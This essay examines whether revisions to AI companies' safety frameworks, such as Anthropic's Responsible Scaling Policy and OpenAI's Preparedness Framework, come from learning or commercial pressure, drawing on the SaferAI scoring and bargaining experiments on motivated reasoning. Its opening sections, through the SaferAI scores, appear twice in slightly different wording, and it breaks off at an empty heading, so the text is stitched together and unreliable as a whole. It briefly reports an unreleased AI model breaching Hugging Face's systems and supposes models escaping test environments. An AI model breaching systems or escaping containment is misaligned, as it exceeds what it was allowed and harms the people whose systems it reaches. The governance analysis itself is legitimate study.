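# Telling Learning from Commercial Pressure When AI Companies Revise Their Safety Policies

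## Safety frameworks and the two explanations for revising them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Frameworks cover very large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers "severe harm", defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

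When developers revise their safety frameworks, they usually say the changes reflect what they have learned. They also sell the models that the frameworks restrict, so a developer can revise a commitment because it learned something or because the commitment had begun to hurt its business. Outsiders who have only the published text often cannot tell which.

### How an if-then commitment works

The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments, which require stronger safeguards if a model reaches a given capability level, called a threshold. A typical commitment in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) uses the threshold CBRN-3, named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and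 deploy them.

The "then" is a set of safeguards, measures that lower the risk from a model. At CBRN-3, Anthropic must meet two standards, both labeled ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The deployment standard addresses misuse. Anthropic must show, by having testers attack its own system, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. The security standard addresses theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, by attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Anthropic expected meeting this standard to take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

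The burden of proof lies with the developer. Anthropic carries out a full assessment when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed in full, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have built up. If the company cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.

Anthropic also promises to delay if the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready. It may first use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those also fall short, it will withdraw the model from use or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. It will also pause training of any equally or more capable model until the security standard is in place. Anthropic said it should rarely need the harsher steps.

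OpenAI's 2025 framework has the same structure, with two capability levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Such a promise requires a developer to spend money on testing and security from the start, but much of the burden comes only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready and the developer has to delay. A developer can therefore keep the promise for years without learning, or showing anyone else, whether it would accept the delay.

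### Who writes the frameworks, and who changes them

Most frameworks date from after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where companies agreed to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve developers that did so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had signed the agreement but not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed nor published.

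In each case the company writes, applies and amends its own framework. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The same officer proposes changes to the policy, and the board approves them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the decision, appoints the group's members and can act without the group. A board committee provides oversight, and the board can reverse a decision. Some of these checks have real power on paper, but all of them are internal to the company.

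Anthropic and OpenAI both call their safety frameworks living documents. Anthropic issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026, when it reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year.

The law has begun to attach penalties and other legal consequences to safety frameworks, though companies still write most of the content. Developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. OpenAI has since written a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier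 Governance Framework*, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own policy, which it says it will "continue to use and evolve".

### Four revisions

Four revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic show the range, from a single footnote to a complete rewrite:

- 15 April 2025: OpenAI issued version 2 of its framework, with new criteria for which capabilities it tracks (OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced it).
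- 14 May 2025: Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard excludes sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, as Anthropic (2026) records in its version history.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite without the earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported as a rewrite.

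Unlike the other three, the August announcement came with no new text. OpenAI had already changed its practice by pausing some training for two weeks, tightening the isolation of its research systems and widening its monitoring. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The date on a new version can therefore be well after the decision it records, which matters when matching revisions with the events that prompted them.

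### Learning and commercial pressure

The companies explain their revisions in nearly the same way. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had "learned a great deal" from its testing, outside experts and the field. Ten months later, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy by saying it had "learned a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

The learning explanation is that a developer revised its commitment because evidence changed its beliefs about the risks, the tests, the safeguards or the world. The rival explanation, commercial pressure, is that the developer revised it because the commercial costs or benefits of keeping it changed, regardless of the evidence on risk.

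Suppose a developer with a commitment like CBRN-3 decides that one of the required safeguards is no longer necessary. It may have run trials in which that safeguard stopped nothing the others had missed. Or a competitor may have released an equally capable model without the safeguard, so the developer now loses customers with each month of delay. The published amendment could be worded identically in both cases.

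Either explanation can also apply when a revision tightens a policy. A developer may add monitoring because an incident showed that its models can get out of their test environments. It may also do so because large customers have started to ask for it, or because it fears worse terms from a regulator. OpenAI's August announcement came after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after the company found that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Even if that is right, it doesn't show how far the company was responding to what it had learned about its models and how far to the damage another breach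 would do to its business.

A developer can have both kinds of reason at once, and sometimes it more or less says so. OpenAI gave four reasons for its 2025 revision. One was experience, and another was that it now released models more often and needed tests that could keep up, so it gave automated evaluations a larger role. That is a sensible response to a faster schedule, but the schedule is a fact about OpenAI's business and is not evidence of whether automated tests detect dangerous capabilities as well as slower ones do.

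Even if the new text is the same either way, the reason for a revision matters to people outside the company, mainly because they have to predict the next one. Those who think learning drives revisions will watch test results and incident reports, while those who think commercial pressure drives them will watch rivals' launches and the developer's own release calendar. The second group will also expect a commitment to be most at risk when it starts to delay a product.

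Why companies revise their frameworks affects how much a regulator should leave to them. A law like SB-53 penalises developers for breaching their own frameworks, so a developer that amends its framework also changes what it can be penalised for. If amendments respond to evidence, that flexibility is useful, since nobody knows yet which safeguards work best. If they respond to commercial pressure, a regulator who wants a particular safeguard to survive has reason to write it into the law. The regulator also has to consider how other companies will react. GovAI's analysts worried that they would treat Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

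Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but that channel is little help to an employee who objects to a proposed amendment. The employee has to decide whether better evidence would alter the proposal, or whether the decision depends on revenue and evidence will make little difference. A customer such as a bank that builds a product on a model may depend on it for years, through several versions of the framework, and wants to know which of today's safeguards will still be there.

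### The SaferAI assessment

The most detailed outside comparison of frameworks comes from Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

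The scores are low. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%; the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. I would not rely on the exact numbers, and neither do Stelling and colleagues, who describe the benchmark as aspirational and acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

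## Safety frameworks and the two explanations for revising them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Frameworks deal with very large-scale harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or that economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to publish such a policy, in September 2023.

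When developers revise their safety frameworks, they usually say it is because they have learned something. But they also sell the models that the frameworks restrict, so they may be revising a commitment because it has become expensive to keep. Outsiders who have only the published text often cannot tell which explanation is right.

### How an if-then commitment works

The core of a framework is a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability level, called a threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, contains a typical commitment, with a threshold called CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons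 and deploy them.

The "then" is a set of safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model. At CBRN-3, Anthropic has to meet two standards, both of which it labels ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The deployment standard covers misuse. To meet it, Anthropic must have testers attack its system and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from it. The security standard covers theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, by attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. Anthropic expected that meeting the security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees.

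The burden of proof is on the developer. Anthropic carries out a full assessment when a model is much more capable than the last one it assessed in full, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have built up. If Anthropic cannot then show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.

Anthropic also promises to delay if the ASL-3 safeguards are not ready. It may first use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those fall short, it withdraws the model from use or, if the problem is security, deletes the weights. It also pauses the training of any model that is at least as capable until the security standard is in place. Anthropic added that it should rarely need the harsher steps.

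OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar structure, with two capability levels. OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

A developer that makes such a promise pays for testing and security work from the start, but much of the cost comes only if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready and the developer has to delay it. The developer can therefore go for years without finding out, or showing anyone else, whether it would accept the delay.

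### Who writes the frameworks, and who changes them

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve developers that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the commitment but not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitment nor published a framework.

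Each company writes, applies and amends its own framework. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. The same officer proposes changes to the policy, and the board approves them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) decides. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without it, but the board can reverse leadership's decisions. Both companies therefore have checks, some with real formal power, but all of them are internal.

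Anthropic and OpenAI both call their frameworks living documents. Anthropic issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026, the last being version 3.4 (2026). OpenAI committed to reviewing its framework at least once a year.

The law has begun to attach consequences to safety frameworks, but it leaves much of the drafting to the companies. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to supply a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with legal requirements in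 mind, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as its own policy, which it will "continue to use and evolve".

### Four revisions

Four revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic show the range, from a single footnote to a complete rewrite:

- 15 April 2025: OpenAI issued version 2 of its framework, with new criteria for which capabilities it tracks, and announced it in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).
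- 14 May 2025: Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, as Anthropic (2026) records in its version history.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite without the earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported as a rewrite.

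OpenAI made its August announcement without publishing a new framework text. It had already changed its practice by pausing some training for two weeks, tightening the isolation of its research systems and widening its monitoring. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The date on a new version can therefore be much later than the decisions behind it, which can make it harder to match revisions with the events that prompted them.

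### Learning and commercial pressure

The companies explain their revisions in nearly the same way. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had "learned a great deal" from its testing, outside experts and the field. Ten months later, Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its safety policy by saying it had "learned a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

One explanation for a revision is learning, which means that evidence changed what the developer believes about the risks, the tests, the safeguards or the world, and the developer changed its commitment to match. The rival explanation is commercial pressure, which means that the developer changed its commitment because there was a change in how much keeping it would cost or earn, regardless of the evidence on risk.

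A developer with a commitment like CBRN-3 might decide that one of the required safeguards is no longer necessary. It may have run trials in which that safeguard stopped nothing that the others had missed. Or a competitor may have released an equally capable model without the safeguard, so that the developer now loses customers with each month of delay. The published amendment could have the same wording in both cases.

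Learning and commercial pressure can also each explain a revision that tightens a policy. A developer may add monitoring because an incident showed that its models can get out of their test environments, or because large customers have started to ask for it, or because it fears worse terms from a regulator. OpenAI's August announcement followed a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by one of OpenAI's unreleased models. It also followed preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much OpenAI acted on what it had learned about its models and how much on the harm another breach would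 do to the company.

A developer can have both kinds of reason at once. OpenAI gave four reasons for its 2025 revision, two of which were experience and the need for evaluations, including automated ones, that could keep up with more frequent model releases. That is a sensible response to a faster schedule, but the schedule is a fact about OpenAI's business and doesn't show whether automated tests detect dangerous capabilities as well as slower ones do.

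Which explanation is right matters to people outside the company, even if the new text is the same either way, mostly because they have to predict the next revision. Those who think learning drives revisions will watch test results and incident reports, while those who think commercial pressure drives them will watch rivals' launches and the developer's own release calendar. The second group will expect a commitment to be most at risk just when it starts to delay a product.

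Why companies amend their frameworks affects how much a regulator should leave to them. SB-53 penalises breaches of the developer's own framework, so an amendment can change what counts as a breach. That flexibility is useful if companies amend their frameworks in response to evidence, since the science of safeguards is young. But if they do so in response to cost, a regulator who wants to keep a particular safeguard has reason to write it into law. The prediction also extends to the rest of the industry. GovAI's analysts worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

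Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but this channel is little help to an employee who objects to a proposed change in the policy itself. That employee has to judge whether better evidence would alter the proposal or whether the decision depends on revenue. A customer, such as a bank that builds a product on a model, may rely on that model through several versions of the framework and wants to know which of today's safeguards will remain.

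### The SaferAI assessment

Stelling and her colleagues work, or worked, at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They ran into the problem while scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores run from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and a firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

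The scores are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The exact numbers deserve only moderate weight. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement. They also scored the companies' written frameworks, which may be better or worse than their practice. In addition, SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

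Two of the twelve companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, updated their frameworks during the assessment, so the researchers could score the old and new versions on the same criteria. In both cases, some commitments had become weaker or vaguer without a clear justification. Two companies that could be compared only because of when they published are a weak basis for claims about the industry, but they show how hard it is for an outsider to tell why a framework changed.

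In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind described one threshold for models that speed up AI research in terms of substantially accelerating progress from 2020–2024 rates, with a doubling as its example. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The company may have found the number unworkable. This is plausible because Anthropic had to clarify a similar definition in April 2026, after readers pointed out that a doubled rate of progress could mean several things. Google DeepMind may instead have wanted more room to decide when a model came close to the threshold. Anthropic's clarification shows that a company can repair such a definition without dropping the number, but it doesn't show why Google DeepMind dropped its own.

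Stelling and her colleagues conclude that without change logs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments. They add that this may matter most when a change comes close to a high-stakes decision to release a model. The conclusion seems right, but it contrasts a cause of change (adaptation) with a direction of change (weakening). A developer can weaken a commitment because it learned that the commitment was pointless, or tighten one because doing so is profitable.

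A change log doesn't settle the matter by itself either, because the company writes that too. OpenAI's 2025 framework came with a log of twelve items. In one, OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills, explaining that it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuous testing by simulated attack. A reader can't tell from the log whether the drills had taught OpenAI little or had merely become hard to fit into a faster release schedule.

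## What counts as learning and what counts as commercial pressure

An outsider needs a narrow definition of learning to tell whether OpenAI learned something about its safety drills or just ran short of time for them. "Finding something out" is too broad, because a developer also finds out that a rival has launched a new model or that a large customer is about to leave, and most people would call that commercial pressure. Nearly every commercial change reaches a company as news, so the definition has to depend on what the news is about.

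### What a developer can learn about

The clearest case of learning is evidence about how dangerous models are, such as OpenAI's preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking ability. Evidence can also point towards less danger. A developer might ask people with an undergraduate science degree to attempt harmless stand-ins for weapons work, some with a model's help and some without, and find that the model made no difference. Relaxing its rules for that reason would also count as learning.

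A developer can also learn how well its tests measure danger, even if its view of the models stays the same. If OpenAI ran automated tests and slower expert-led tests on the same models, it could learn how often the automated tests miss a capability the experts detect. A low miss rate would be a reason to rely on automated tests, however often OpenAI released models.

Developers also learn how well safeguards work and what resources they take to build. The success rate of the testers who attack Anthropic's CBRN-3 safeguards is evidence of how much protection those safeguards give. Anthropic could find out how many employees its security standard takes only by doing the work. Finding this out counts as learning because even a developer with no interest in profit would have a limited number of engineers and would need to know how many the work requires.

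Finally, a developer can learn what rivals and governments will do. If it wrote its commitments expecting its peers to make similar ones soon, it would have had to lower that expectation when some of the companies that had signed up at Seoul published nothing. A developer that had expected no American state to regulate frontier models would have learned otherwise when California passed SB-53.

Learning in this sense doesn't have to lead to a true belief or a good policy. If a small trial misleads a careful company into removing a safeguard it needed, the company has still learned from its evidence.

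### What changes the payoff

Commercial pressure is a change in what the company itself gains or loses by keeping a commitment instead of revising it. This can change even when the danger and the evidence about it stay the same. For example, a company with few customers loses little by keeping a promise to hold back a model for a month until its safeguards are ready. Two years later, with a hundred times the revenue, it would lose far more.

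Commercial pressure involves more than revenue. Companies that train frontier models have to keep raising money, and investors may take a delay as a sign that a company is falling behind. They also compete for researchers. Some want to work on the most capable models, and some will leave if their employer drops a safety promise. Government contracts can also give a company reason to loosen or tighten its safety policy. A defence ministry may want fewer restrictions on how it uses a model, or it may refuse to buy until the developer protects the weights better.

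Liability usually gives companies a reason to strengthen their safeguards, but not necessarily their commitments. A company that causes a disaster will find it harder to defend itself in court if it ignored an obvious precaution. But under a law like SB-53, a vague promise is harder to breach than a precise one, so it is safer for the developer. A company worried about fines could therefore improve its safeguards while making its framework less specific.

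Reputation matters with customers, investors and regulators. After a breach like the one at Hugging Face, all of them may want to see new controls, and a developer can add these without having changed its mind about the danger.

The payoff covers only the company's own gains and losses. Harm to strangers counts if it leads to lawsuits or lost customers. If the company cares about that harm for its own sake, that concern is one of its goals. Goals matter a great deal when a single piece of news affects both safety and profit.

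### Three hard cases

One check is to imagine giving the developer's new information to an outsider who wants to prevent the harm and has no stake in the company. If the outsider would make the same revision, the information bears on safety, but if only someone with a share in the profits would make it, the revision is a response to commercial pressure.

Suppose a company learns that its rivals will not match one of its safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about making pathogens. This forecast of the rivals' behavior bears on safety because someone the filter turns away can go to a rival's model, so the filter prevents less harm than the company had assumed. It also changes the company's payoff from keeping the filter, because customers who find the filter annoying can go to the same rival.

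The outsider might agree to relax the filter, but only if the rival's model is about as capable and as easy to get. The outsider also wouldn't accept the argument as a reason to relax every safeguard. If the danger is that a company's own models get out of their test environment, a rival's carelessness adds a second danger but doesn't make containment less useful.

Whether relaxing the filter counts as learning depends on the company's goals. A company that wants to minimise total harm has learned that the filter does less good. A company that wants profit is responding to commercial pressure from lost sales. A company that holds itself responsible for whatever its own model helps people do has no safety reason to relax the filter.

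The next case is a safeguard that takes more staff time than expected. Suppose Anthropic's security standard had taken 20% of its employees instead of 5–10%. The belief is the estimate of staff time, and the payoff is what those employees would otherwise have earned for the company. The company would have learned something, but to show that the safeguard takes too much staff time, it would also have to compare the safeguard with another use of the same people. The outsider could well agree to dropping the safeguard if the company moved those employees to other safety work that it expected to prevent more harm, but would have no reason to agree if it moved them to the next product.

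The classification again depends on the company's goals, but here the staff's new assignments may reveal them. It also depends on whether the estimate was wrong or staff time became more valuable. If the work took 8% of employees, as forecast, but the company had grown so quickly that an hour of an engineer's time was now worth three times as much, only the payoff would have changed, and nobody would have learned anything about the safeguard.

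The hardest case is a company that loosens a rule because it believes moving more slowly would reduce its influence over safety. It argues that governments and other developers listen mainly to the leading companies, and that safety researchers need access to the most capable models. It also argues that a long delay would make it fall behind and leave the important decisions to less careful companies. These claims may be true, and evidence could count for or against each of them. But loosening the rule also helps the company stay among the leaders, which brings in revenue, investors and staff.

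This place is therefore both commercially valuable and useful for safety. A company that cares only about safety and one that cares only about profit would both try to keep it, and might loosen the same rule to do so. Whether the change counts as learning or commercial pressure depends almost entirely on the company's goals, which are hard to infer from its conduct.

When a company argues that keeping a safety commitment would reduce its influence, it helps somewhat to ask what has changed since it made the commitment. If it already valued influence then, that belief alone can't explain the revision. Perhaps it found evidence that short delays reduce its influence more than it had thought, or perhaps a rival had just come closer. It also helps to ask what the company would refuse to give up, because the same argument works against any commitment that slows it down, including those it wanted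 influence to promote. A company that is serious about the argument should be able to name some safeguards it would keep even if that meant losing its lead. The argument can still be correct, since a developer that goes out of business loses its influence.

### How interest shapes belief

In the cases so far, the company forms its beliefs from the evidence before it considers its interests. But those interests often influence people while they are still deciding what the evidence shows. This is called motivated reasoning, which means gathering or weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one has an interest in.

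*The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), an influential psychology paper, distinguishes two kinds of goals people can have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer and use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use those that seem most likely to produce it. Kunda argues that people with a directional goal reach the conclusion they want only if they can construct a justification for it that seems reasonable.

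Motivated reasoning is possible only when the evidence leaves room for interpretation. Developers who have just watched a model break into a well-defended network will find it hard to conclude that it is bad at hacking. Most evidence about dangerous capabilities is less clear than that.

In an AI company, motivated reasoning would begin with the choice of what to study. Suppose a safeguard is delaying a launch. Someone reasonably proposes a study of whether it is redundant, but nobody proposes studying whether the safeguards that aren't delaying the launch are too weak. Each study may be honest and competent, but over a few years the company will collect many reasons to remove safeguards and few reasons to add them.

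Evaluators also have to decide when to stop investigating. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability and each run of a test has a 20% chance of missing it. An evaluator who runs the test once will wrongly clear the model 20% of the time. If the evaluator instead accepts any clean result immediately but repeats the test after a worrying one, up to three runs in total, the chance of wrongly clearing the model rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, assuming the runs are independent. Real test runs tend to share the same flaws, so the true figure would probably be somewhere between 20% and 49%. The evaluator might have a good reason for every repeat, such as a bug in the setup, but looking for bugs only after worrying results makes a wrong clearance more likely.

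The last step is to interpret ambiguous results. Whether a model reaches CBRN-3, for example, depends on how much help counts as significant. If participants in a small trial do a little better with the model than without it, one reader can say that the trial found no compelling evidence of danger, and another that it failed to rule danger out. The burden of proof in Anthropic's framework leaves less room for interpretation, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has met that burden. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, has said that he felt pressure on such judgements.

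Commercial pressure can also push a company toward finding its models dangerous. The company might sell protection against hackers, or benefit from rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Its evaluators might then accept the first alarming result and rerun only the tests that gave reassuring ones.

### The bargaining experiments

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that self-interest has changed what someone believes, because people with different interests usually also have different information. An accident victim and an insurer may disagree about the value of a claim because each wants a different answer, or because each knows something the other doesn't.

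In 1993, Loewenstein, Babcock and two colleagues removed the difference in information by giving both students in each pair the same file on a real accident claim. One student acted as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. According to a review by the legal scholar McAdams (1998), the plaintiffs predicted that a judge would award, on average, $14,527 more than the defendants predicted. The gap was nearly half of the actual award, $30,560.

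Pairs whose predictions were further apart were also less likely to settle. However, personality could explain both, since stubborn people might make extreme predictions and also refuse to compromise.

The same researchers tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by varying when the subjects learned their roles. In each pair, one graduate student played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 after a collision, and the other played the car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. A Texas judge had also read them and decided on an award, which the researchers kept secret until the end. Before negotiating, each subject wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and their guess at the judge's award.

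The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. As Autor (2006) explains in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, which the driver paid to the motorcyclist out of an initial $10. Both sides submitted offers every five minutes. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint; otherwise, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. A pair that never agreed had to accept the judge's award, so both had good reason to settle.

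Some subjects learned their role before they read the file. Others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and written down their estimates. Of the pairs that learned their roles early, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those that learned them late. McAdams adds that the two sides' estimates differed only in the pairs that had learned their roles early.

The timing separates interest from information because so much else was the same. By the time they negotiated, all the subjects had read the same pages, knew which side they were on and stood to gain or lose the same amounts. The groups differed in whether the subjects had an interest in the case *while they were reading about it*. If the failures had come only from wanting more money, the late group should have failed just as often. Personality can't easily explain the difference either, since the researchers set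 the timing and stubborn people couldn't choose it.

The late group had also written down its estimates before learning its roles, and people may be reluctant to abandon a number once they have recorded it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reading neutrally from the effect of having recorded a neutral estimate. Either way, the bias depends on having an interest before forming a view.

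The subjects seem to have believed their own estimates. They had nothing to gain by bluffing, because they knew the other side wouldn't see the estimates, and they earned a bonus for guessing within $5,000 of the judge's award, though it was only $1. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes another task, in which the subjects rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. The ratings differed more by role when the subjects had learned their role before reading.

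Better evidence of sincerity comes from attempts to remove the bias. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 49 pairs of business students, all of whom knew their roles from the start. Some pairs had to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and 96% of them settled, compared with 65% of the others. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in those pairs and $21,783 in the others. The students had known the unfavourable facts but had given them too little weight. In earlier work, the researchers had told subjects about the bias, but this made no difference because the subjects expected it in their opponents and thought they were immune.

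More information may not help either. McAdams reports that the 1995 experimenters thought giving both sides more information about a dispute might even make settlement less likely. This is plausible if the extra information gives each side more to select from. An AI company that runs more evaluations has more evidence, but also more results to choose from.

### From students to companies

The size of the effect is uncertain, even for students. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs that learned their roles early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the old and new data together favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication successful, partly because how subjects weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole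 effect of knowing their role. It seems best to have some confidence in the direction of the result and very little in the difference of 22 percentage points.

Experience doesn't seem to remove the bias, at least among negotiators, although students negotiating for a few dollars may not resemble experienced people deciding about a product worth billions. Babcock and colleagues cite studies in which seasoned negotiators of teachers' contracts and experienced trial lawyers showed signs of it. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 American law students, summarise earlier research as finding that lawyers and law students tend to make self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a client. Employees who assess a model also act on behalf of somebody else, so this finding is relevant to them.

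The evidence from real negotiations is weaker than the experimental evidence in one respect. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania in which the researchers couldn't assign anyone to a side. Autor points out that the negotiators may have answered the survey strategically, and that some other factor may explain the pattern.

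The findings about negotiators don't transfer directly to AI companies. In the experiments, two people with opposite interests read the same file, and the gap between their judgments reveals the bias. A developer that assesses its own model usually has no opponent with the same access, so no one can make that comparison. A company also consists of many people whose interests differ. A safety team may be rewarded for finding problems and a sales team for launching on time, while a board may listen to both. This arrangement could correct the bias, or worsen it if the people who control promotions all want the same answer, and experiments on pairs of students can't show which happens.

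The subjects also had to estimate an award that a judge had already made, so the researchers could check their answers, but often nobody can check a company's estimate of what a model would do in the hands of a terrorist group. Motivated reasoning is therefore probably harder to constrain in companies than in the laboratory, though no experiment described here tested that.

The experiments make it reasonable to suspect that commercial interest affects how developers read their evidence. Their most important limit is that they can't show that it produced any particular revision. Like the students who learned their role early, a company always knows its interest before it looks at the evidence, and nobody can run the same company again without that interest to see whether it would make the same revision.

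### Three routes to a revision

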